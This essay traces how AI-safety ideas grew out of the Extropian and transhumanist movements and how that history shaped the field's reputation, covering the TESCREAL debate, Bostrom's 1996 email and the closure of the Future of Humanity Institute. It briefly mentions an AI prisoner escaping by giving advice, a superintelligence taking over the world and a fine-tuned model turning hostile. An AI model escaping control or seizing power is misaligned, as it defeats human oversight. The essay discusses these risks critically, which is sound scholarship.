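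Altman and Brockman also argued that even if an AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). In 1998, Bostrom proposed to meet the danger by giving the machine good values, and he thought police would then be unnecessary. Altman and Brockman want people to keep control even over a machine with good values. Their view is closer to Vinge's, who doubted that a much greater mind could be anyone's tool.

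The suggested measure of progress is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower scores. The measure is simple, but a company could keep a model's perplexity within an agreed limit and still make the model more capable by training it on programming or research tasks.

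The proposal also leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it and what would happen if one didn't. In a comment with the same title as OpenAI's post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Vinge had argued that no country would hold back from a technology that gave its rivals an advantage. Altman and Brockman want the rules to apply to every company because they accept that cautious companies may fall behind, but they have not yet explained who could make the others comply.

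## What did these origins do to the field's reputation?

In 2009, a computer scientist who brought up superintelligence risked looking silly, whereas in 2026 the heads of AI companies write policy documents about it. One possible reason for the earlier stigma is that the people who had been discussing superintelligence until then also planned to freeze their bodies and meet on the far side of the universe.

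Nobody appears to have tested experimentally whether these origins affected the field's reputation. Psychologists could do so by sending the same argument about the dangers of AI to several hundred computer scientists, telling half that a professor wrote it and the other half that it came from a transhumanist mailing list, and comparing the ratings. The existing evidence is weaker and consists of newspaper profiles, the reasons that academics and funders gave for their doubts, and a few surveys that asked about AI but not about Extropians.

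Doubters also had reasons unrelated to the ideas' origins. Until about 2012 computers were poor at recognising objects in photographs, and the people who worried about superintelligence had few technical results to show. If doubt came mainly from the weakness of AI, it should have faded as the machines improved, but if it came mainly from the ideas' origins, it should have lasted unless people forgot or hid those origins.

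### The profiles of 1994 and 1995

In October 1994, *Wired* published Ed Regis's *Meet the Extropians*, which described a party where the software engineer Romana Machado, dressed as the State in black vinyl, led a man dressed as the Taxpayer on a leash. *The Politics of Transhumanism*, a later account of the movement, cites Regis on why Max More changed his surname from O'Connor. More said he wanted a constant reminder of his goal, "always to improve, never to be static".

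The *Observer*'s cover story followed five months later. McClellan found about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people reading the mailing list. The institute was an office upstairs in More's apartment. Members greeted one another with "Upward and Outward!" and a special handshake. One of them, who called himself Jay Prime Positive, was choosing the bodies he would have after uploading. More wanted the oceans and the air to be privately owned. McClellan wrote that it was hard not to dismiss such people as "techno-nuts", but he said that scientists in respectable American laboratories were "batting around the same ideas".

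The *Ottawa Citizen* ran a shortened version, *Up, up and away* (McClellan, 1995), on 1 April. Its editors kept the detail that Machado modelled for lingerie catalogues, but cut the references to her free encryption program and to Robin Hanson's proposal for a market in ideas, an ancestor of today's prediction markets.

McClellan's article doesn't mention any danger from AI. The Extropians he met were cheerful about machines, and he teased them for being cheerful about everything. In June 1999 Alex Heard, an editor at *Wired*, wrote to More's mailing list for help with an issue about things "we all want but don't have yet". He suggested life extension, flying machines, teleporting and head transplants, and the closest he came to AI was "better computers". In these cases the press hadn't noticed the warnings about AI, so it didn't ridicule them. But it did make the movement look odd, which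 could embarrass members who became known for something else.

Some members said things that were worse than odd. Goertzel recounted an exchange in which the critic Mark Dery said he would not compare failed species of reptile with people at the bottom of society, and Hans Moravec answered, "But I would." Goertzel admitted that, put this way, Extropianism starts to seem like "a dangerous and weird fringe philosophy". He then listed respectable people who supported it, beginning with Marvin Minsky.

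### What did AI researchers object to?

The researchers who met at Asilomar in 2009 belonged to a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had set up the year before and asked to address "the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties about AI. The chairs, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University, published an interim report in August 2009, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009).

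One of the panel's three subgroups dealt with loss of control. Horvitz and Selman attributed this fear to lay people, science-fiction writers and "futurists", and grouped Ray Kurzweil's hopes for a singularity with films about robot revolts as "radical" views. The panel doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or that AI systems would escape human control on a large scale. It suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable.

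The interim report doesn't include that explanation. The panel also proposed to reassure people about an "intelligence explosion", although some of its members wanted a better definition of the term. Springer reprinted the text in a 2012 book on the singularity, still titled *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*.

The panel clearly associated the worry with unscientific people. In *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), The New York Times's report on the meeting, Horvitz compared talk of the singularity to the Rapture, the belief that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven. A reader called Strudelkugel posted the story on the technology site Slashdot and picked out Horvitz's remark that "Technologists are replacing religion" as the "money quote".

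But Horvitz and Selman also wrote that AI scientists openly called the pace of progress "somewhat disappointing". A researcher who has spent twenty years on a basic problem, such as getting a robot to find a door handle, will find an intelligence explosion hard to believe in, whoever proposes it.

Selman recalls in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel (Selman), that the warnings "came from outside AI" and that members thought them too alarmist. Many AI researchers had since changed their minds, he wrote, mainly because "machine perception is starting to work (finally!)". For fifty years they had built planning and reasoning systems on the assumption that something else would do the seeing and hearing. Once neural networks could do that, the older methods became far more useful. Selman added that hardly anybody in the field had predicted this, and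 that many researchers had given up on neural networks.

This suggests that AI's limited abilities influenced the panel more than the fringe associations of the people warning about it. The same people had been giving the warnings all along, and opinion shifted when AI improved. But this is one man's explanation, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published during the same five years, may also have changed opinion.

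Philosophers started discussing the subject earlier. David Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the singularity's speculative flavour might explain why academics had resisted the idea, and he thought the resistance was a shame. Two years later, in *The Singularity* (Chalmers), he replied to 26 commentaries on his article. AI had not improved much in the meantime, but a famous philosopher had made the subject respectable enough to argue about. Some of the 26 contributors had been interested in it long before.

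### Karnofsky's three objections

Holden Karnofsky ran GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. In 2010 he wrote on its blog that the risks of AI deserved serious discussion, and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion". He didn't think the Singularity Institute was a good way to address those risks, and in May 2012 he explained why at length in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012).

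Karnofsky first objected that a Friendly AI would be extremely dangerous. Even if the institute proved that its AI would be friendly, and 100 of the most intelligent and experienced people in the world checked the proof, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. He quoted Wei Dai's comment that cryptographers often prove a system secure and then discover a mistake in the proof, or in their definition of "secure". Cryptographers can repair the system afterwards, but nobody could repair a superintelligence that had already taken over. The institute replied that it had always said Friendly AI was very hard, and that this was a reason to work on it.

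Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, compares possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. He used the word agent for a program that calculates the best action and then carries it out. He argued that if programmers can separate the calculating from the acting, they can leave out the acting. They could then use a very intelligent tool to study how to make an agent safe.

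The institute answered that tools have hidden dangers too. In 1993, Vernor Vinge had imagined a prisoner that could offer only "helpful advice" and escaped by offering it. The institute also argued that agents are more useful than tools, so even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent. The second reply has held up well, since companies now compete to sell AI agents. But Karnofsky was right that the institute had hardly argued the point in public before he raised it.

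Third, he thought the institute's scenario depended on too many assumptions. AI might improve gradually, and the tools people built along the way might change the world so much that any theory of Friendliness written in 2012 would be useless. He gave this more than a 90 per cent chance. The institute replied that its case didn't depend on a sudden jump. It argued that if machines eventually do most of the world's work, and they don't automatically do what people want, somebody has to study how to make them do it.

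The rest of his complaints were about the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements, and even its best-known supporters, Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, seemed to disagree with it about AI. Its staff believed they were unusually rational but had achieved little to support that belief. In 2009 somebody had stolen $118,803 from it, about 22 per cent of that year's budget. Luke Muehlhauser, the director, saw a draft and said the complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing.

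Karnofsky did not mention Extropians, cryonics or transhumanism in his post, and he even praised Yudkowsky's writing. The institute itself brought up its image in its reply. It complained that people mistook its subject for science fiction or apocalyptic religion, and conceded that a new organisation could start without the institute's bad reputation.

### When experts say nothing

Four years later Karnofsky described his earlier thinking more fully in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had met the argument in 2007 and found it interesting, but many people he talked to thought it "wacky" and "silly". He assumed that when an idea has so little support, there is usually a good reason. Since no computer scientist with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's views, he supposed that the experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to publish.

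In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and got to know people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly had no counterarguments. They weren't interested in the subject, or they avoided it "for fear of appearing unserious to others".

Silence from experts is evidence against an argument only if they would have spoken up for a good one. But researchers kept quiet because the subject had a bad name, and Karnofsky took their silence as a sign that it deserved one. This is the clearest documented case of the field's reputation harming it. Karnofsky doesn't say how much of the bad name came from transhumanism and how much from grand claims, amateur authors or the comparison with films.

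Karnofsky had skimmed *Superintelligence* before publication and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, because he thought its message was very similar to the institute's, though more careful. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem. By early 2015 Karnofsky had concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that Bostrom and the institute's staff had thought about the question as much as anyone.

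This comes close to testing whether the argument's source affected its reception. An Oxford professor published by a university press got a hearing for an argument that an unaccredited institute had been making for years. But the professor also wrote more clearly, and neural networks had improved a great deal by 2014. Karnofsky lists what he learned about machine learning among his reasons for changing his mind. He had thought programmers would be able to see how an AI reached its conclusions, and deep learning made that look unlikely.

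Karnofsky wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) that he used to see AI risk as "a strange preoccupation" of effective altruists and now thought they had been early. He also decided to take more interest in simple arguments that have surprising conclusions and make people uncomfortable. This policy will sometimes find a neglected truth, but many cranks make such arguments too, so he insisted on investigating them first. The same year, nine years after he first heard of AI risk, he announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would make it a major priority.

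### New names

Advocates had begun to change their vocabulary well before then. Humanity+ had dropped "transhumanist" from its name, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had dropped "singularity". In 2013, the institute gave a practical reason for its change. It had sold its Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and had agreed to prevent confusion between the two names.

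Early in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he won't use the word "singularity", partly out of concern for reputation, because it has acquired "techno-utopian connotations". His other reason is that people mean too many things by it, which is a good reason given how the list's 1998 debate ended.

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues went further in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Their main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or stick a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out new ways to clean. They wrote that researchers could study accidents without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

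A researcher could do useful work on the vase problem without accepting anything about superintelligence, though some readers may see the new vocabulary as disguise. The work also gave the field problems that a graduate student could work on and publish, which it had lacked. If the field's reputation then improved among computer scientists, both the new vocabulary and the technical results, which arrived together, deserve credit.

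### The email of 1996

The Extropians list has a public archive, however, so its members' old messages can resurface. On 9 January 2023 Bostrom posted *Apology for an Old Email* on his website. He had heard that somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing material and decided to publish the worst of his own messages first.

Bostrom had written the email in 1996, in a discussion of offensive ways of communicating. Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, from Oxford's student newspaper, quotes it at length. Bostrom wrote that he liked the sentence "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and thought it was true. He said he didn't dislike black people, but that most people would hear the sentence as hatred, and he used a racial slur to show what they would hear. He advised that list members might enjoy such bluntness among themselves, but that it would do them "some personal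 damage" with everyone else.

In the apology he called the email disgusting, said it did not represent his views "then or now", and noted that he had apologised for it within 24 hours. He said that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care was deeply unfair and could affect people's abilities. He left it to others to debate whether genes also contribute to differences between groups. He said he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the word, but favoured giving parents wide choice in genetic screening.

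Much of the criticism concerned the apology. Bostrom had strongly condemned the slur but had not plainly said that the claim about black people was false, even though there is no good evidence that genes explain such differences. One black student who had studied philosophy told Cherwell it terrified her that someone who could have taught her would suggest her race made her less intelligent. Another said the affair had "tainted" her time at Oxford. The Faculty of Philosophy rejected "both the views themselves and the abhorrent language". The Centre for Effective Altruism, which might have been expected to defend him, condemned his "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words".

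The university investigated, and Bostrom later added an extract from its findings, dated 10 August 2023, to his page: "we do not consider you to be a racist". The university also accepted that the apology was sincere. Bostrom chose the extract, which contains an ellipsis, and published no other part of the outcome there.

The press treated the story as one about a famous philosopher. The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing 'Disgusting' N-Word Mass Email* was labelled "exclusive", although anyone could read the email on Bostrom's website. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and 'Father' of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* did connect the email with his work, pointing out that he had listed "dysgenic pressures", meaning that less intelligent people might have more children, among the threats to humanity. His 2002 paper on existential risks, which contains that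 list, also said that such a change would be far too slow to matter.

The email is good evidence of what a member could say on the list and of Bostrom's judgement at the time, but it has no bearing on whether a machine would resist being switched off. Its effect on the field's reputation is hard to measure, because people who decided to avoid AI safety after reading about it left no record.

Bostrom also wrote that it would probably have been best if everything on the list had been "buried and forgotten", because others had since developed its good ideas elsewhere. But the archive lets historians check who argued that a superintelligence might not be moral, and it shows that Bostrom did.

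### Why did Oxford close the institute?

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024, fifteen months after the apology. Cherwell's headline, *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*, could easily lead a reader to think the accusation was the reason for the closure.

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute gave a different reason for its closure, "increasing administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy. In 2020 the Faculty stopped the institute from raising money and hiring, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Anders Sandberg, in his final report, quoted by the Oxford Times, called this "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy". The university said the decision had been difficult and thanked the researchers, but did not give a reason.

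The freeze began more than two years before the email came to light, so the email can't have caused it. The email could have influenced the late 2023 decision, but neither the institute nor the university has said that it did.

Ough collected the grievances. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's Outlook accounts and travelled without filling in risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty kept paying. Staff in turn invented a unit of administrative effort, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into their account. In August 2021 a senior researcher, Owen Cotton-Barratt, resigned with a letter saying that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university, and the letter reached the Faculty.

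The two sides also valued different things. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the philosophers cared about papers in prestigious journals, while the institute cared about "cool ideas that could improve the world". If the institute's origins contributed to its closure, they probably did so through habits like this one. An organisation that likes to pursue an idea the afternoon it comes up, as people did on the lists, will find a university slow and will seem careless to its staff.

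### What have surveys measured?

By late 2023, it was no longer rare for AI researchers to think that AI might be catastrophic. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people that autumn who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Only about 15 per cent of the people invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer.

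For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about AI risk and the arguments for it. While 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent, or about 23 people, had heard of instrumental convergence. Even if the sample were perfectly random, the true share who had heard of it could be anywhere from about 13 to 29 per cent.

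The experts fell into two groups. One saw AI as a tool people can control, and the other saw it as an agent people may be unable to control, which is roughly the distinction Karnofsky drew in 2012. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with the concepts. Field suggests that explaining the concepts better would help. That may be true, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so their worry could have come before their familiarity with the concepts.

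Neither survey asked why people had not read the arguments. An expert may never have heard of instrumental convergence because colleagues consider the subject disreputable, or because the term comes from philosophy and she builds speech-recognition software. The results do show that concern is much more common than familiarity with the vocabulary. At least half of Field's sample must have thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe but never heard of a central argument for expecting one.

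*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews publications rather than opinions. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases up to 1 November 2023, added papers cited by or citing 11 influential ones, and cut the 2,783 candidates to 383. They sorted the risks these papers dealt with into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, such as an image classifier that fails when some of its training pictures are mislabelled. Most of this work looks like ordinary safety engineering.

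Some writers argue that presenting AI safety as a project to prevent extinction may drive away researchers who work on safety for other reasons, and may make people who doubt the extinction argument resist safety measures in general. They mention the field's ties to effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism, and describe a "divisive and sometimes unhealthy atmosphere".

The origins could plausibly still do harm in this way, but a count of papers can't show that anyone stayed away from the field. Their method also makes the field look broader than some of its members would say it is. They searched for words beginning with "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", so they were bound to find many papers on robustness, and they left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. If an engineer who dislikes the movements does the same research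 under the name of robustness, the research still gets done, but she and the alignment researchers may never read each other's work.

### From "cult" to "regulatory capture"

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won computing's highest prize for their work on neural networks, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signing it meant endorsing the concern about extinction, which signing the open letter of 2015 had not required.

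A week later the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that AI risk had become a "cult", the word the *Observer* had used about the Extropians 28 years before. He also borrowed an economist's account of why places ban alcohol. Baptists support a ban because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because they can charge more for illegal whiskey. In his view the believers in AI risk were the Baptists, and the bootleggers were company executives who wanted rules to keep out competitors.

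By the autumn of 2026 the second charge had become more prominent than the first. In September Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. President Trump dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity as a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). In November Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called this "regulatory capture", which means that an industry gets the government to write rules that suit it, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

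Both charges question the honesty of the people giving the warnings, whereas calling them a cult assumes they are sincere. A hoaxer doesn't believe his own warnings, and an executive who wants to capture a regulator doesn't have to. As reported, neither man mentioned the Extropians, cryonics or science fiction. They didn't need to, because critics can point to a simpler motive in a trillion-dollar industry than in a mailing list.

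The charge of regulatory capture deserves an answer, because fixed costs do favour large companies. If tests and audits cost $100 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.2 per cent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $200 million would spend half. The waiting period would instead hold back whichever company had the strongest models, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. Capture also doesn't explain why people who gain nothing from the rules support them. Bengio, for example, works at a university, and in October 2026 he urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies.

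Some critics still cite the field's origins, and Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres centered their TESCREAL argument on them. Gebru and Torres mostly attack AI companies from the left, whereas Trump and Sacks were defending the industry from regulation.

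## Does where an idea came from count against it?

In April 2024 the journal *First Monday* published Gebru and Torres's main paper on TESCREAL. The acronym covers transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a hope of spreading minds through space), the rationalism of LessWrong, effective altruism and longtermism, which treats our effects on the distant future as one of the most important matters in ethics. Gebru and Torres ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarised the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In steps, the argument runs:

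1. The seven movements share people, texts and values, including a belief that technology will bring paradise or doom.
2. All of them connect to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed, and they keep some of the eugenicists' attitudes.
3. People with these beliefs fund and lead the race to build AGI.
4. The race produces systems with no defined purpose, which nobody can test properly, and talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm they already do.

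### Do the seven belong together?

The shared membership is easy to document. Yudkowsky moved from the Extropians list to singularitarianism and then rationalism, and Bostrom was on the same list before developing the ideas that longtermists now cite.

The movements also share assumptions, as Brennan concedes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a mostly hostile reply. Brennan says that a medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would notice how much they agree on, such as elections and the right to criticise rulers. Similarly, Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will do much to decide the future, and that our descendants should spread to the stars.

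Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Some effective altruists worry about AI but don't accept transhumanism. Suppose half the people who hold one of these beliefs also hold any given other. If the beliefs were otherwise unrelated, only one in 64 of those people would hold all seven. The beliefs are related, so the real share is probably higher, but nobody seems to have measured it.

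James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, object that the TESCREAL bundle combines opposing political views. In their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they argue that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres ignore. They repeated the argument two years later on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025). In *EcoSocialism and the Technoprogressive Perspective*, Hughes traces this left-wing tradition through 250 years of Enlightenment thought.

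"Conspiracy" is an unfair word for an argument that relies on public writings, press investigations and known donations. But Hughes and More's Extropians do differ politically. The Extropians trusted markets to distribute new treatments, whereas Hughes wants governments to make them available to everyone. Hughes isn't neutral, though, because he once hoped to combine the movement's fractious factions into one growing party, according to a review of his book *Citizen Cyborg* in The New Atlantis.

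*“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021) gives better evidence of division. It examines cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence projects and identifies three partly conflicting visions of the future. The Promethean vision rests on individual freedom, the spontaneous vision rests on markets, and the scalar vision adds up everyone's interests over the long term.

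These views could lead to quite different policies. If a woman wanted to make a thousand uploaded copies of herself, at some small risk to everyone else, a Promethean would say that nobody may stop her. A believer in markets would ask whether the copies could earn enough to support themselves. Someone who adds up interests would stop her if future generations stood to lose more than she gained.

Taillandier finds that all three visions share an interest in a "cosmic" human destiny, which supports Gebru and Torres's argument. But the study traces the visions to the crisis and remaking of liberalism after the Second World War, which is a different origin from eugenics, though a movement can have both.

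R. U. Sirius questioned whether longtermism belonged to the transhumanism he knew. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town* (2023), an interview with Torres, he recalled editing the transhumanist magazine *h+*. Between 2007 and 2010, he said, you mostly heard about life extension and other enhancements, and uploading was very speculative. The idea of sacrificing nearly everybody to imaginary future people "did not seem to be much in circulation". When he took the job, he warned the people hiring him that he was a leftist with a libertarian streak. One said "me too", and another wasn't even sure about the libertarian streak.

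Torres thought this sounded right. In Torres's account, early transhumanists wanted a posthuman civilisation largely because they hoped to live in it, and turned to the far future during the 2000s as they realised how many people it might hold. One editor's memory can't establish what a whole movement believed, and Bostrom had argued in a philosophy journal in 2003 that lost future lives make preventing extinction the first priority. Still, if the editor of the movement's own magazine hardly came across the idea, it can't have been what united the movement.

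Torres also accepted that transhumanists vary politically, and said the label was meant to "gesture at the worst aspects", which had become the most influential. This is weaker than the claim in step 1. If someone picks out the worst ideas from seven movements, those ideas will resemble one another partly because of how they were chosen.

### Eugenics and the race for AGI

Eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and stopping others from doing so. Their best-known link to transhumanism is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres describe a second wave of eugenics in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvements within a single generation. Its supporters deny sharing the old prejudices, but Gebru and Torres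 cite offensive statements by leading figures, support for Charles Murray, who has written about race and IQ, and a preoccupation with IQ. Torres told Sirius that, according to a report by Carla Cremer, effective altruists had a secret ranking system that took points off people with IQs below 120.

This is good evidence that some of the attitudes survived, but weaker evidence that the programme did, since governments carried out the old eugenics by force and the Extropians wanted governments to leave people alone. Bostrom's 1996 email is further evidence that the attitudes survived. Dale Carrico, who teaches rhetoric at Berkeley, doesn't think free choice settles the matter, because somebody still decides what counts as an improvement. *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (Carrico, 2013) brings the charge of eugenics against both transhumanists who would engineer an ideal human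 and conservatives who would ban treatments people want to preserve a "natural" one. Torres told Sirius that altering embryos to prevent horrific diseases could be permissible, but feared that it would lead to enhancement.

All this matters a good deal for genetic policy, but it matters for AI mainly through the idea of intelligence. A superintelligence only has to do better than people in one field after another. That doesn't require a common scale, so the idea still makes sense if intelligence isn't a single quantity, as critics of IQ argue, and a machine can't simply have more of it.

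Torres attributes the race to build AGI to both profit and the TESCREAL beliefs, and cites DeepMind, whose founders spoke at Singularity Summits, as evidence of the beliefs' influence. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, makes a comparison that allows for both causes. The sociologist Max Weber argued that Calvinists' fear of damnation made them work and save, which helped start modern capitalism. Farrell thinks visions of eternal life may similarly have persuaded people to fund AI models that would otherwise have looked too speculative. If so, the visions explain how the race began better than why it continues, since a company that earns billions from AI has a reason to build more of it whatever its founders believe.

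The same beliefs also lead some people to oppose the race. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, quotes Torres's view that accelerationists and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. That may be true of the distant future, but Andreessen and Yudkowsky would give a government opposite advice on whether to permit a larger AI model next year.

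Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, explains the disagreement differently in a working paper, which presents the concern with safety as a strategy. In this account, transhumanists replaced their optimism with warnings and went on promoting the same technologies. Bostrom's softened wording of the 1990s fits this account, as does his 2003 advice to build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care. The account fits Yudkowsky badly, because he gave up his own plan to build the technology and now wants a treaty against it.

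Step 4 is about engineering, and readers can judge it without settling any of this history. If a program looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays, an engineer can tell from its purpose which mistakes to count and which patients to include in the tests. She can't do this for a system that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres conclude in the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, that such systems "cannot be appropriately tested for safety".

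Companies can still test for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons, so "cannot" is too strong. But alignment researchers have found evidence for the underlying worry. Jan Betley's team trained a model to write insecure code, and it also became hostile when answering unrelated questions. Tests of its code alone would have missed that. The worry would be just as serious without Huxley's writing.

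### Old hopes in new terms

Carrico's main complaint about transhumanism was older and had less to do with where its ideas came from. Carrico (2007) argued in *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* that futurists had translated three attributes of God into technology, and that each drew its plausibility from something ordinary.

| Attribute of God | "Superlative" version | Ordinary counterpart |
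|---|---|---|
| Knowing everything | Superintelligence | Well-supported knowledge |
| Being able to do anything | Superlongevity | Health care that people consent to |
| Perfect goodness | Superabundance | Shared wealth |

In medicine, the argument goes, real progress against disease makes a campaign for immortality sound reasonable, and the old wish for eternal life makes it exciting. People then stop asking who will pay for the treatment and who will get it. Carrico thought this was bad for democracy and told readers they didn't need to join a "Robot Cult" to argue about technology. Hughes's institute published the essay while Carrico was a fellow there.

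Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, agreed with Carrico in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies* (2009) that superlative talk was nonsensical and harmful, but denied that transhumanism depended on it. Carrico had suggested that without the exaggeration, transhumanism would amount only to support for universal health care and reproductive choice. That may be nearly true for someone who mainly wants better treatments for ageing, but it leaves out superintelligence, whose possibility doesn't depend on how people talk about it.

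Carrico's judgement of AI has aged poorly. The 2013 essay compares expecting a superintelligence from faster chips to expecting one from a growing pile of sand. Faster chips weren't enough by themselves, but together with better methods and a lot of text they produced systems that now help design their successors.

The science journalist Adam Becker makes a similar case in the book *More Everything Forever* (2025). Becker sees an "ideology of technological salvation" in Silicon Valley, whose believers expect AI to solve every problem and carry humanity into space. In an interview, *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (Hendrix, 2025), Becker traces this ideology to eugenics, Christian beliefs about the end of the world and bad readings of science fiction.

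Becker's best arguments don't rely on that ancestry. One is that growth has to stop. At 3 per cent annual growth, energy use doubles about every 23 years. Humanity now uses roughly 20 trillion watts, so in about 300 years it would need as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and some 700 years after that, the whole output of the Sun.

Another concerns Sam Altman's suggestion that people could build a superintelligence and ask it to deal with climate change. Becker answers that we already have most of the technology we need but lack political agreement, so a superintelligence could solve the problem only by taking over the world, "and we don't want that". Yudkowsky could have said the same, since a machine that really had this goal might find taking over the surest way to achieve it.

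In a passage quoted by the NZ Herald, Becker ends the book by recommending the deepest scepticism towards anyone who claims to know the one inevitable future. That advice is equally good for promises of paradise and predictions of certain extinction.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces Gebru and Torres's own language about secular religion to Christian debates of the early and mid twentieth century. If a view's origins were enough to refute it, every view would be refuted, including these critics' own.

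### Phosphorus and the painted thermometer

Around 1669 Hennig Brand, a Hamburg alchemist, boiled down a large quantity of urine, hoping to make gold, and discovered phosphorus. His reason was absurd, but anyone who repeats the procedure properly gets phosphorus. Farrell compares today's AI prophets to the alchemists at the court of Rudolf II in Prague, but alchemists sometimes made real discoveries, as Brand did. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from, without looking at the reasons for it, is called the genetic fallacy.

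An idea's origin does matter, however, when it shows that people would have believed the idea whether or not it was true. The idea may still be true, but their belief is no evidence for it, so you need other evidence. Similarly, if you believe a room is at 20 degrees because a thermometer reads 20, and then discover that somebody painted the reading on, you have lost your reason for believing it. The room may still be at 20 degrees, but the thermometer would have shown that number at any temperature.

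Becker makes an argument of this kind when he says that tech billionaires have found a philosophy in which their own interests coincide with humanity's. An executive who gains from believing that AI will solve everything would probably believe it whether or not it was true, so the executive's confidence is very weak evidence for it. But Gebru and Torres argue that warnings of extinction also benefit companies, by letting them present themselves as humanity's protectors. If both optimism and warnings are good for business, we should discount both when they come from executives and look for evidence from people with less to gain.

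Agreement is also stronger evidence when people reach a belief separately. Suppose you give a claim a 20 per cent chance, then learn that some engineers believe it, and that they are three times as likely to believe it if it's true as if it's false. Your odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a 43 per cent chance. If equally reliable philosophers worked it out on their own, the odds become 9:4, or 69 per cent. If the philosophers copied the engineers, the chance stays at 43 per cent. If both groups would have believed the claim whether or not it was true, the chance returns to 20 per cent.

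If you can check an argument yourself, you don't have to trust the person who made it. But few people can check everything, and a group that wants a conclusion may stop looking for objections once it has an argument for it. An outsider can then use the idea's history to decide what to check more carefully.

### Unintended goals

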